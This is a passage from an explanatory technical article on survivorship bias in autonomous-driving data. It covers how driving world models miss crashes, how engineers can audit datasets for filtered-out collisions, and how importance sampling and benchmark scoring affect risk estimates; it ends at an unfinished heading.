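People judged the outcomes by eye, which leaves room for bias when the researchers are testing their own model. To reduce this risk, the labelling program hid the model names and showed the videos in random order, according to the supplement to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. This is better than open labelling, although a labeller might still recognise a model from its visual style.

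The researchers don't report how many people labelled the videos or how often they agreed. Agreement matters most for borderline cases, such as two cars that overlap slightly in the image or a video that breaks down just before contact. But labelling errors would have to affect most of the scenes to close the 74-percentage-point gap between GEM and the neutral model. Errors could more easily change the false collision rates, where one mislabelled video out of 50 shifts the rate by two points.

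Each model also generated only one video per scene. A recall of 9% could mean that Vista always predicts the crash in nine scenes and never in the others, or that it has a 9% chance of predicting the crash in each scene. Generating ten or twenty videos per scene would show which is closer to the truth.

### Whether crash-free training data is the cause

The test shows that two models rarely predict crashes that really happened. Survivorship bias explains this only if their training data caused it, and the comparison with the neutral model doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

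The neutral model's training set included 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 safe clips from MM-AU. The 100 test scenes came from a part of MM-AU that the researchers had kept out of training, so the model hadn't memorised them, but it had learned from the same kind of cameras, roads and estimated paths. Vista and GEM ran with their released weights, without extra training on MM-AU. The neutral model also has a different training objective and uses different settings to generate video. Any of these differences could contribute to its higher recall.

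The researchers trained a version of their model without the objective that gives more weight to surrounding road users, and used it to test whether those road users followed prescribed paths. They report no version trained without the crash clips, which would be needed to test the claim about training data.

Models with no special training on driving can fail in a similar way. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) includes examples in which general video models couldn't produce a plausible crash. Given the first frame of a rear-end crash video, Stable Video Diffusion generated distorted but fairly normal driving. In another example, a blurred vehicle passed in front of the ego vehicle without hitting it. The neutral model was built from Stable Video Diffusion, so running the base model on the same 100 scenes would be a useful check. If the base model also had low recall, logs of careful driving couldn't be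 the only explanation. Its own training data might also have included few crashes, or it might be poor at predicting abrupt motion.

The closest published experiment to the missing comparison, in *AD-R1*, uses a different type of model, one that predicts which small cubes of space around the car will be occupied, and by what. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that such models have an "optimistic bias" that can, for example, make a pedestrian vanish from the predicted scene when the car's given path leads straight at one.

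Yan and colleagues created failures by taking safe nuScenes recordings and computing new ego paths that led off the road, into a solid object or into another road user. They worked out what the original scene would look like from each new path. Their Risk Foreseeing Benchmark measures how closely a model's prediction for an unsafe path matches the correct future.

| Model | Overlap with the correct future |
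|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0% |
| I²-World | 30.9% |
| I²-World design with synthetic failures in training | 37.2% |
| The same with further changes to the model | 40.2% |

Adding synthetic failures to the training data raised the score by 6.3 points, about two-thirds of the total gain over I²-World. This is better evidence that training data matter, because the model stayed much the same. But the correct futures are also synthetic. In them, a car on a collision path passes into a wall or another vehicle, and nothing in the scene reacts. The model may have learned to keep objects in place when the viewpoint changes, which is useful but only part of predicting a crash. The main results also include no false collision rate, so they don't show whether the model now predicts too many collisions on safe paths.

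A controlled version of the dashcam test would train two copies of the neutral model from the same starting weights. Both would train on the same number of MM-AU clips with the same procedure, but one would have ordinary driving in place of the crashes. The test would compare the copies on unseen crashes, similar-looking near misses and calm driving. If the copy trained on crashes had higher recall, with few false collisions in the near misses, that would be strong evidence that the missing crashes caused the problem. A third copy could train on crash videos cut off just before impact, to show whether models need footage of the impact or only of the dangerous approach.

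The original training took 1,496 A100 GPU-hours, so each extra copy would be expensive but affordable for a university group. The experiment would still not show whether a particular dataset lacks crashes because they are rare, because actions are missing, or because the data was filtered by outcome.

### Narrow predictions in ordinary driving

A model can also miss crashes because the futures it generates vary too little, even if it isn't biased towards safe ones. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from another team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested eleven models on 200 recordings of ordinary driving. Each model generated 16 futures per recording, and a program measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead.

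If a model's probabilities are right, the real outcome should look like one more sample from the model. When ranked with the 16 generated values, it is equally likely to take any of the 17 places, so it should come first or last in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It did so in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In a case that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures generated by a model called Orbis 2.

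Some of the errors made driving look more dangerous than it was. Of the five models with a significant bias in the gap to the car ahead, three, including Vista, made the gap too small and two made it too large. Vista also had a worse overall accuracy score than a forecast that ignored the scene and drew its values from other recordings of the same kind. Some of its missed crashes may come from generally poor prediction, or from a tendency to leave out unusual events in general.

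Liu and colleagues selected their recordings using only what happened before the prediction started, so they can test whether a model's probabilities match how often events actually happen. A test on scenes chosen because they ended in a crash cannot do this. Their 200 ordinary recordings, however, are unlikely to include many crashes, if any. Combining the two approaches would require a large set of dangerous encounters, chosen before anyone looked at how they ended.

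### Tests involving developers

Employees of the carmaker Li Auto co-wrote *AD-R1*, and NVIDIA researchers worked with Chen and colleagues on their test of crash physics. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos3, of which Cosmos3-Nano had the smaller error. The real outcome fell outside all 16 of its predicted futures in 29.5% of cases, and its predicted gaps to the car ahead were not significantly biased in either direction. This is one of the better results in the benchmark, but it covers ordinary traffic and does not measure collision recall.

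Neither the dashcam test nor *DriveOddsBench* includes a model from Waymo or Wayve. Waymo has demonstrated a world model that replays a recorded drive along a different route, according to Zhang and colleagues. Such a demonstration can show that the video responds to a new path, but it doesn't measure how often the model predicts a collision when one would occur.

A company with a test fleet could run a better version of the dashcam test than outsiders can. Its vehicles record their own positions, so it wouldn't need to estimate their paths from video, and their sensors can track the other road users up to the impact. It could also measure the false collision rate on near misses from the same cameras, where a wrong prediction is most likely.

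## Auditing a dataset for missing outcomes

An engineer can check a dataset for missing collisions before training a model on it. This takes less work than testing a finished world model, and it can help distinguish outcome filtering from rarity and missing actions, which a test on a trained model can't do. The strongest checks require access to the steps that produced the dataset, but others need only the finished files.

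### Counting records at every stage

The most direct check is to count collisions and safe endings separately before and after each processing stage, and to record the reason for every removal. A stage that keeps 95% of safe endings and 5% of collisions is filtering by outcome, even if its purpose is to remove blurred video. The two retention rates can also be used in the odds formula to correct a risk estimate.

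Traffic researchers have published a good example of this bookkeeping. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran a naturalistic driving study, in which about 3,400 people at six sites in the United States drove as usual between 2010 and 2013 while cameras and sensors recorded them. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, trace what happened to the files, each of which usually covers one trip:

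| Stage | Files removed | Files left | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | 6,559,367 | – |
| Basic checks | 75,370 | 6,483,997 | Missing or unusable video (54,468), equipment tests, unidentified drivers |
| Review of who was driving | 971,097 | 5,512,900 | Drivers who had probably not consented (684,733), nobody driving (221,051) |

Most of these reasons have little to do with how a trip ended. Missing video is more worrying, because a hard impact can break a camera. Hankey and colleagues think many of the files without video came from equipment tests. If the files without video were ordinary trips with the same crash rate as the rest, they would contain about 15 crashes. The true number could be higher, but nobody can label the outcome of a trip without video.

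The next stage was a search of the remaining files for crashes and near misses. A dozen algorithms flagged moments such as hard braking, and trained staff checked these by watching parts of about 6.7% of the files. They identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near misses, and Hankey and colleagues warn that more of both remain undetected. An engineer who treated all the other trips as safe would therefore mislabel some crashes. This would lower a risk estimate very slightly more than deleting those crashes would, because each one would also be counted as a safe trip.

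The few records missing from a dataset can be concentrated among the worst outcomes. The project's public website has 1,541 crashes, eight fewer than the full count, and Hankey and colleagues note that the full count includes roll-overs that don't appear on the site. If all eight missing crashes are roll-overs, the website lacks only 0.5% of all crashes but about 7% of the most severe category. An audit that counted crashes without recording their severity would show only the 0.5% loss.

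Crash datasets need the same accounting. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* started with 8,815 accident videos for training and extracted 6,194 crash clips, so about 30% of the videos dropped out. The paper attributes the losses to failed quality checks, fewer than 25 frames, and missing annotations, but doesn't report how many videos were lost for each reason. An auditor would want separate counts because a violent impact can cause failed quality checks or too few frames, while missing annotations may have nothing to do with the crash.

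Stage-by-stage counts can't include events that were never recorded. SHRP 2's recordings started about 30 seconds after the driver turned on the ignition, so they miss anything that happened while the driver was pulling out of a parking space. In the earlier 100-Car study, which recorded 241 drivers around Washington, DC, 13 of 82 crashes either happened while the computer was still starting up or had incomplete data for other reasons, such as a failed camera.

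### Sending known crashes through the filter

If the original records are gone but the filter still exists, an engineer can run a set of known crashes through it and count how many it keeps. If it keeps 10 of 200, the estimated retention rate for crashes is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%.

The same test also needs safe clips, because a filter that rejects 95% of clips regardless of outcome doesn't bias the risk estimate. If 190 of 200 safe clips survive, safe clips are 19 times as likely as collisions to stay in the dataset, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 35 times. That is clear evidence of outcome filtering, but a correction based on it could be wrong by a factor of almost two in either direction. Narrowing the interval would require testing more collisions, since more safe clips would barely change it.

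The test crashes should vary in severity. If 160 of the 200 are minor and 40 are severe, the ten that survive the filter might all be minor. The retention rate for minor crashes would be about 6%, and zero survivors out of 40 severe crashes would be consistent with any rate up to about 7%. The engineer couldn't tell whether the filter keeps severe crashes at a different rate, and such a difference can change which of two actions is estimated to be riskier.

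SHRP 2 shows how much a trigger for saving recordings can miss. Besides using automatic triggers, the study found crashes through participants' reports, fresh damage that staff noticed on cars, and a button drivers could press after an incident. These crashes can serve as test cases for the triggers, and Hankey and colleagues mention a table of which methods found, or could have found, each event. The most productive trigger, which responded to braking of at least 0.65 g, fired in 626 confirmed crashes, at most about 40% of the total.

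A company that saved only hard-braking clips would therefore have lost most of these crashes. Many were minor, though, and 637 of the crashes on the public website were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn. A trigger based on sudden sideways acceleration caught 218 crashes, so a recorder with several triggers would lose fewer.

An auditor who has two separate ways of finding crashes can estimate how many both missed. Suppose a trigger finds 80 crashes, drivers report 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The trigger found 40 of the 50 reported crashes, or 80%, so its 80 crashes should be about 80% of all crashes, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists contain 90 different crashes, so about ten are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently. If both are better at finding severe crashes, the lists will overlap more than they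 would by chance, and the estimate of missing crashes will be too low.

Both methods test only the steps the engineer can run or observe. Test crashes can pass every filter in a company's pipeline and still be missing from its published dataset because a manager decided not to release them. The test crashes also have to resemble the real input. Dashcam crashes might fail a quality check because of the camera, so the safe clips in the comparison should come from the same kind of camera.

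### Comparing near misses with collisions

An auditor with only the finished dataset can compare its ratio of near misses to collisions with the ratio in a naturalistic driving study. A much higher ratio in the dataset suggests that someone removed collisions. In principle, careful driving affects this ratio less than it affects a collision count, because cautious drivers also have fewer near misses.

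The counts in the reference studies differ widely. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the same near-miss count as Hankey and colleagues and a total of about 35 million miles. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports much higher counts from the same project.

| Source of the counts | Miles | Crashes | Near misses | Near misses per crash |
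|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | about 2 million | 69 | 761 | 11.0 |
| SHRP 2, lower counts | about 35 million | 1,541 | 2,705 | 1.8 |
| SHRP 2, higher counts | over 32 million | over 1,900 | over 6,900 | about 3.6 |

The search method explains part of the disagreement. SHRP 2 staff were mainly looking for crashes, so they reviewed the most violent movements first, and Hankey and colleagues expected that substantially more near misses than crashes were still undetected. The higher counts are consistent with this. The 100-Car study found about five times as many near misses per mile as the lower SHRP 2 count, but its urban roads or different judgements about what counts as a near miss may also contribute to that difference.

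The definition of a crash affects the ratio even more. Both studies count a tyre striking a kerb as a crash, which a dataset of collision videos would probably leave out. Excluding the lowest severity level raises the ratio to 3.0 for the lower SHRP 2 counts and to 23 for the 100-Car study.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 near misses and 5 collisions, not counting tyre strikes. The reference ratios imply between 43 and 333 collisions, so the dataset is probably missing collisions. If all the near misses are still there, the ratios imply that the dataset has kept between 1.5% and 12% of its collisions. With 40 collisions, the result would be inconclusive, because the 100-Car ratio would show nothing wrong while the SHRP 2 ratio would suggest that almost 90% of the collisions were missing.

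An auditor should also compare the dataset's ratio of near misses to crashes with a ratio for the same kind of conflict. In the 100-Car study, conflicts with a vehicle in the next lane produced 115 near misses and one crash, while single-vehicle incidents produced 48 near misses and 24 crashes. A collection of cut-ins with 100 near misses and no collisions would be unremarkable by the next-lane ratio, but an auditor who used the single-vehicle ratio would wrongly expect about 50 collisions.

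The National Academies Press' *Naturalistic Driving Study* (2015) cautions that SHRP 2 data are meaningful only if researchers understand how the drivers, vehicles, roads and crashes in them relate to those nationwide. Auditors who compare a self-driving fleet with SHRP 2 likewise need to understand how the two differ. A professional safety operator might turn more potential crashes into near misses than a SHRP 2 volunteer would, which raises the ratio of near misses to crashes without any filtering. The comparison also can't detect a filter that removes near misses and crashes at the same rate, because the ratio stays the same.

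### Correcting crash statistics for under-reporting

Official crash statistics provide another reference, but they omit many minor crashes. Only 15 of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car study (about 18%) were reported to the police. If police records list 150 crashes over the distance a fleet covers, this share implies about 820 in all. Because the share comes from only 82 crashes, the 95% interval for that total is wide, from about 540 to 1,300.

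Applying that correction to serious crashes would be a mistake. More than half of the 69 crashes the researchers could analyse fully involved only a tyre strike or a light contact, which few drivers would report. Crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag are reported to the police far more often. An auditor who uses one average for every severity will expect too many serious crashes and could wrongly conclude that some are missing from a complete dataset.

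It may be better to compare only crashes serious enough for a police report. Hankey and colleagues judged that 271 of the SHRP 2 crashes were probably this serious, although nobody knows how many the drivers reported. Over 35 million miles, that is one crash per 129,000 miles. A fleet that records a million miles of similar driving should have about eight such crashes, and the chance of finding none is about 0.04%.

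This result would show that the fleet or its data is unusual, but it wouldn't identify outcome filtering as the cause, because careful drivers and easier roads can also reduce crashes. Filtering is more likely if near misses per mile are normal and collisions are absent than if both are rare.

### Gaps at a filter's threshold

A filter with a fixed cut-off can leave a visible edge in the data. To look for one, an engineer can plot a histogram of the minimum time to collision in each clip. The counts should change gradually, so a sudden drop below a round value such as one second suggests that a filter removed those clips.

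Suppose successive 0.1-second ranges contain 42, 36 and 30 clips, and the next one, just below one second, contains only 4. The trend predicts about 25. If the expected count is 25, the chance of finding 4 or fewer is less than one in a million. This is strong evidence that clips were removed, even though the engineer has never seen the filter or a deleted clip.

The test works best when an engineer already suspects a particular threshold. An engineer who checks 50 possible thresholds for an unusual drop, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A drop found this way needs confirmation in another part of the dataset.

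Some gaps have a physical cause. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz explain in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* that in adaptive cruise control, for example, the car brakes or steers away once time to collision falls below a set threshold. Such a car could record few clips with very short times to collision because it prevented those situations. An engineer can check whether the braking command regularly starts near the suspected threshold. Because a car takes time to slow down, the minimum time to collision would usually fall somewhat below the threshold, so an intervention should leave a less abrupt edge in the data than deleting clips would.

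A recording trigger creates the opposite cutoff, because it keeps severe events and drops mild ones. If a dataset were collected using only SHRP 2's hard-braking trigger, its distribution of peak braking would start abruptly at 0.65 g, and it would contain no near misses with gentler braking.

The test doesn't detect a filter that removes only collisions, because the near misses remain and the counts still decline smoothly almost to zero seconds. It may also miss a filter that combines several measures. SimScale's driving score, for example, mixes time to collision with progress and comfort, so its cut-off would be blurred in a plot of time to collision alone. If the engineer can recalculate the score, plotting it would show the cut-off.

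### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

When a filter has removed only the collisions from a dataset, the remaining near misses can suggest how many collisions are missing. One method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. It fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends that curve to the missing collisions.

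Take 100,000 clips, of which 400 have a minimum time to collision below 1.5 seconds. On average, these 400 fall 0.3 seconds below that threshold. The simplest curve for such a tail is exponential, which means that the number of clips shrinks by the same factor with every further 0.3 seconds. The factor is *e*, about 2.72. Going from 1.5 seconds down to zero takes five steps:

400 → 147 → 54 → 20 → 7.3 → 2.7

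A minimum of zero is a collision, so the curve predicts about 2.7 collisions. In general, if *N* clips fall below a threshold *u* and the scale of the tail is *σ*, the expected number is

*N* × e^(−*u*/*σ*)

If collisions are independent, the chance of finding none when 2.7 are expected is e^(−2.7), or about 7%, which is mildly suspicious at most. With five times as much data, 13.5 collisions are expected and the chance of finding none is about one in 700,000, so their absence would be strong evidence of a problem with the dataset.

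The calculation assumes the scale is known exactly. An estimate from 400 clips has a standard error of about 5%, so the scale could plausibly be from 0.27 to 0.33 seconds. Over that range, the expected number of collisions rises from 1.5 to 4.2, and the chance of finding none falls from 21% to 1.4%.

Assuming an exponential curve adds a larger uncertainty. Extreme-value theory generally uses the generalised Pareto distribution, which has an extra shape parameter *ξ*:

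*N* × (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

A negative *ξ* makes the tail thin out faster than an exponential and eventually stop, and a positive one makes it thin out more slowly. An *ξ* of zero gives the exponential curve. In the example, small changes in shape have a large effect:

| Shape *ξ* | Expected collisions | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 68% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7% |
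| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.1% |

With 400 clips, the standard error of the shape parameter *ξ* is about 0.05, so we can't reliably distinguish −0.1 from 0.1 using the near misses. Depending on the true value, the absence of collisions could be unremarkable or very unlikely. Five times as much data would reduce the standard error to about 0.02. Even if *ξ* were at the low end of the new range, about −0.044, the curve would predict 7 collisions, and the probability of finding none would be about 0.1%.

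The method also needs independent clips and an accurate measure of time to collision. If each near miss appears in ten overlapping clips, the 400 cases may represent only 40 encounters. If another filter has already removed the closest near misses, the curve fit has to account for the gap. Otherwise, the curve's tail will be too short and it will predict too few collisions.

### Whether near misses and crashes share a process

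Extrapolating from near misses to crashes depends above all on crashes being more extreme versions of near misses. This assumption is reasonable if a driver's reaction time to the same kind of cut-in varies, since a slightly slower reaction turns a near miss into a crash. The assumption fails if crashes mostly begin in a different way, for example with a driver who never looks up.

Traffic studies offer mixed evidence on combining near misses with crashes. Seacrist (2020) notes that adding near misses gives more precise estimates of what raises risk, sometimes enough to reach statistical significance when crashes alone couldn't. But Seacrist also cites a 2010 analysis by Guo and colleagues, which found that crashes and near misses differed significantly in the number of contributing factors when the conflict was with a vehicle ahead.

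In the 100-Car study, most near misses with a vehicle ahead happened while that vehicle was moving, but in all 14 crashes it had stopped. In 86% of the crashes, the following driver had been more than two seconds behind when the conflict began. An auditor who fitted a curve to near misses between moving cars would be extrapolating to crashes that usually start differently. Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but the pattern is strong enough to justify fitting separate curves for conflicts with stopped and moving vehicles.

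Time to collision can also measure the wrong danger. In one crash in the 100-Car study, the driver swerved to avoid the car ahead, grazed its rear corner and hit a telephone pole, while the radar lost track of the car. A program that measured only the time to collision with vehicles ahead could record this as a near miss or fail to record it. The researchers also found that vehicles in near misses often moved almost exactly as they did in ordinary driving, so people still had to check the video.

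SHRP 2 also supported four projects that examined the statistical relationship between collisions and substitutes such as conflicts or near misses, according to its *Safety NDS Research Reports*. One of them combined crash data with substitute events by location, using a common measure of how much driving took place there. This is a sensible way to test the assumption because it shows whether places with more near misses also have more crashes. But even a strong relationship across locations wouldn't prove that a particular curve predicts the right number of crashes.

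It helps to test the extrapolation on a complete dataset before using it in an audit. An engineer can hide the crashes, fit the curve to the near misses, and compare the predicted number of crashes with the hidden count. If the prediction is wrong for one kind of conflict, a shortage of collisions of that kind in the audited data is weak evidence of filtering.

### Checking which actions are present

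None of these comparisons shows whether the data include the actions a planner will evaluate. To check this, an engineer can group the clips by situation and count the drivers' responses in each group. The table gives an invented example for cut-ins.

| Gap when the other car cuts in | Driver brakes promptly | Driver brakes late | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 metres | 6,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
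| 10 to 20 metres | 4,000 | 300 | 40 |
| Under 10 metres | 900 | 12 | 0 |

Drivers hold their speed in about 17% of the clips, so a simple count of actions would not reveal a problem. But they never do so when the gap is under 10 metres. The 12 late reactions at that distance are also too few to estimate the collision risk precisely. Even if all of them ended safely, the 95% upper bound on that risk would be about 22%.

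Adding outcomes to the table can help distinguish missing actions from outcome filtering. An empty cell means that nobody in the remaining data took the action. If a cell has 300 late reactions to very close cut-ins and no collisions, the collisions may have been filtered out, and a simulator or simple physics may show that some of those reactions should have ended in a crash. A filter can also empty a cell if the action nearly always led to a collision and the filter removed every collision.

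An audit should count distinct encounters. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* repeated clips of turns five times to balance the training set, which then had 23.3% right turns, 18.6% left turns, 21.4% stops and 36.7% straight driving. The repetition may help a model learn to follow a turning path, but it adds no new turns, and the overall shares don't show what drivers did in any particular dangerous situation.

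Label errors matter most in cells with few clips. When SHRP 2 staff labelled the same crashes and near misses a second time, they gave the same answer to 91% of the questions on average, but to fewer than 80% of those about the driver's evasive manoeuvre. If one in five labels can change on a second viewing, an engineer should watch every clip in a cell of 12 before relying on them.

Choosing the situations is the hardest part, because it is easy to group clips by whatever the dataset already records. For object detection, Diviš and colleagues started instead from what a car has to do. A car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 93 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. A system trained to stop for obstacles at that speed therefore needs examples at least that far away.

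In a count across six public datasets, nuScenes had 2,464 vehicles beyond the stopping distance, Lyft Level 5 had 1,574, A2D2 had four, and ONCE, Waymo Open and KITTI had none. There were even fewer pedestrians at that range, with 55 in Lyft Level 5, six in nuScenes and none in the others. The shortage is partly technical, since the laser sensors in the Waymo data reached only 75 metres. Including a one-second reaction time would add 36 metres to the stopping distance and leave even fewer examples.

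The same approach works for actions. The engineer lists the manoeuvres that the planner can choose in each situation and then looks for them in the data. This doesn't reveal why the recorded drivers chose them, so even many examples of a merge can mislead if drivers merged only when they saw the other car hesitate. The engineer also needs a rough idea of what is common on the road. SHRP 2 includes 20,000 randomly selected moments of driving, with every driver represented, for this kind of comparison. Hankey and colleagues point out that drivers often check their mirrors before a crash, but only because they check them often at any time.

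### What safety standards require

Three standards give developers a reason to audit their datasets for missing outcomes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, such as when a camera system doesn't recognise an overturned truck. It requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, sets out a life cycle for datasets that includes requirements, checks and maintenance. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument that an autonomous product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

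These standards give developers a framework for showing that their data are suitable but let them choose many of the numbers. Before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Diviš and colleagues made a related complaint that development processes can comply with functional safety standards without setting concrete thresholds for a system to pass before release. A developer who claims that a dataset is representative would therefore have to choose and defend a limit, such as requiring a quality filter to keep at least 90% of known crashes. About 30 test crashes would be enough to support that limit with 95% confidence if the filter kept them all, but the developer would need more if it rejected any.

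## Checking a planner's risk estimates against outside evidence

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they set aside from its dataset before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal missing collisions, because whatever removed them from the training records also removed them from the held-out ones.

Suppose a company records 200,000 merges and filters them, keeping 5% of those that end in a collision and 95% of those that end safely. An engineer then trains a model on a random half of the remaining merges. The table shows the other half before and after filtering.

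| Gap | Predicted risk | Collisions in held-out records, filtered | Collisions in the same half, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.005% | 3 of 56,946 (0.005%) | 60 of 60,000 (0.1%) |
| Medium | 0.11% | 30 of 27,960 (0.11%) | 600 of 30,000 (2%) |
| Short | 1.3% | 100 of 7,700 (1.3%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |

Collisions in the unfiltered records are 15 to 19 times as common as the model predicts. The model still looks perfectly calibrated on the filtered records, because its predictions match them in every row. Ranking measures would not reveal the error either, because a filter that depends only on the outcome preserves the order of the risks. One common ranking measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collision has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe ending.

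Held-out data fail in the same way when drivers choose when to act. In the earlier example, a driver read other drivers' cues before merging, and they yielded in 96.4% of her merges. They would yield about as often in a held-out part of her log, but only 60% would yield to a planner that merged regardless of their cues.

A small unfiltered sample can be more useful than a large filtered one. In 200 unfiltered merges into medium gaps, the model predicts about 0.2 collisions, while the true average is four, a risk of 2% per merge. Two or more collisions would occur only about 2% of the time if the model were right, but they occur about 91% of the time at the true risk. Most real collision risks are far lower than 2% per merge, though, and need larger samples. At a true risk of one in 100,000, the same test takes about 400,000 merges, so developers use simulators.

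### Scenes where the human driver also failed

NAVSIM, the family of benchmarks that includes navhard, provides some outside evidence about planners because a program checks each planned path for collisions and broken rules. A zero on any penalty term normally makes the whole driving score zero, but NAVSIM's second version has an exception, which *PlanWAM* (2026) sets out as a formula. If the recorded human driver scores zero on any term, including at-fault collisions, the program gives the planner full marks on that term, whatever the planner did.

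*DriveFuture* (2026) sensibly justifies the exception as a way to avoid false penalties caused by labelling errors or by manoeuvres that the situation required. Suppose a driver crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry. Without the exception, a planner that did the same would score zero for driving in the wrong direction.

However, the formula gives the planner full marks on any term the human failed, even if the planner failed in a different way. If the driver went a few centimetres over the mapped edge of the road to leave room for a cyclist, a planner that left the road entirely would also get full marks for staying on it. Similarly, in a scene where the human driver caused a crash, a planner that also crashed would lose no marks for the collision, even though the situation is already known to be dangerous.

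Human drivers seldom crash in recorded data, so the exception probably affects the collision term in few scenes, and some of those may be labelling errors. An evaluator could check by calculating the score with and without the exception and looking at every scene where the two scores differ.

Readers also need to check which version of the benchmark a paper used. *DriveFuture* marks some published scores as predating a fix to this rule. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes navhard as 450 original scenes with 5,462 continuations, whereas Tian and colleagues gave 244 and 4,164. In any version, the score grades the path a planner chose, so a planner with badly wrong risk estimates could still score well if they happened to rank the right path first.

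### Importance sampling

To measure a planner's risk in a simulator, engineers need a traffic model, which determines how often each situation occurs and how the other drivers behave. They can then run many simulated encounters and count the collisions. Dangerous situations are as rare in a realistic simulator as on the road, so most of the runs are wasted.

Suppose dangerous cut-ins make up 0.01% of real encounters, and the planner collides in 5% of them. The true rate is five collisions per million encounters. In 10,000 ordinary runs, an engineer would expect to see one dangerous cut-in and probably no collisions.

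Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight, which is the real probability of its situation divided by the probability of drawing it in the simulation:

estimated risk = (1/*N*) × Σ *C*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *x*ᵢ is the situation in run *i*, and *C*ᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The traffic model supplies *p*, and the engineer chooses *q*.

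Suppose the engineer draws dangerous cut-ins in 10% of 10,000 runs, or about 1,000 runs, and 50 of these end in collisions but no other runs do. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or five in a million. Its standard error is about 14%. Without importance sampling, the engineer would need about ten million runs for the same precision.

That 14% covers only the kind of collision the engineer thought to look for. The other 9,000 runs contained no collisions, which by the rule of three limits the risk in ordinary encounters to about one in 3,000. But ordinary encounters make up nearly all of traffic, so the runs alone can't rule out another 333 collisions per million, 67 times the estimate. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that methods of this kind may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.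 This can happen when the system has a weakness in situations that the sampling rarely draws.

### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights are accurate only if the traffic model is. Suppose the model understates the frequency of dangerous cut-ins tenfold, and they actually make up 0.1% of encounters. The correct weight is then 0.01 and the true rate is 50 collisions per million, so the estimate of five is ten times too low. The simulation results don't reveal this error, because they would include the same 1,000 cut-ins, 50 collisions and relative standard error either way. More runs would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

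Survivorship bias can return through the traffic model. If engineers build the model from recordings with the worst cut-ins filtered out, it will give those cut-ins too little weight, even if the simulator can reproduce each one perfectly.

Recordings from outside the simulator can reveal the error. In 100,000 unfiltered encounters, the model predicts about 10 dangerous cut-ins, but about 100 would actually occur. This check needs no collisions, so it takes far less data than measuring a collision rate. But it doesn't test the 5% figure, which depends on what the simulated driver does after cutting in, such as braking or speeding away. Real near misses show how often drivers do each.

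A broader check is to let simulated human drivers control every car and compare their crash rate with real drivers' rate on the same roads, using crash statistics corrected for under-reporting. The rates could still match because two errors cancel out, for example if the model has too few dangerous cut-ins but makes drivers too slow to react to them. Comparing each type of crash separately makes this less likely. Researchers have kept working on both the model and the sampling. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 on learning a driving environment with realistic statistics and on using reinforcement learning for safety validation.

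### A highway test from 2018

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of a whole driving system with importance sampling. The researchers simulated about two kilometres of a California highway with the ego vehicle and five other cars. Because nobody knows exactly how real drivers behave, they trained several models to imitate drivers in public videos of highway traffic, then drew each simulated driver from the range between those models.

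A program chose what to sample by running a batch of simulations, picking out the most dangerous few per cent, shifting the sampling towards similar situations, and repeating the process. It learned to box in the ego vehicle and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster.

A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for one of the two planners tested.

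| Threshold | Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs | Plain simulation, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling was clearly more precise for the rarest events, but made little difference at the two higher thresholds. O'Kelly and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times in their abstract. The last three estimates are lower than those from the long plain simulation, and at 0.19 seconds the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. This could be a small case of the underestimation that Xu and colleagues mention, or it could be chance, particularly as all the thresholds use the same runs.

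The experiment compares two ways of measuring risk inside one simulator, so it can't show whether either figure is right for the real highway. O'Kelly and colleagues wrote that the probability means something only if the traffic model can be estimated from data. They also argued, correctly, that the method can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is wrong. This helps engineers look for faults, but the weights attached to those scenarios would be wrong too.

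### Generated crashes

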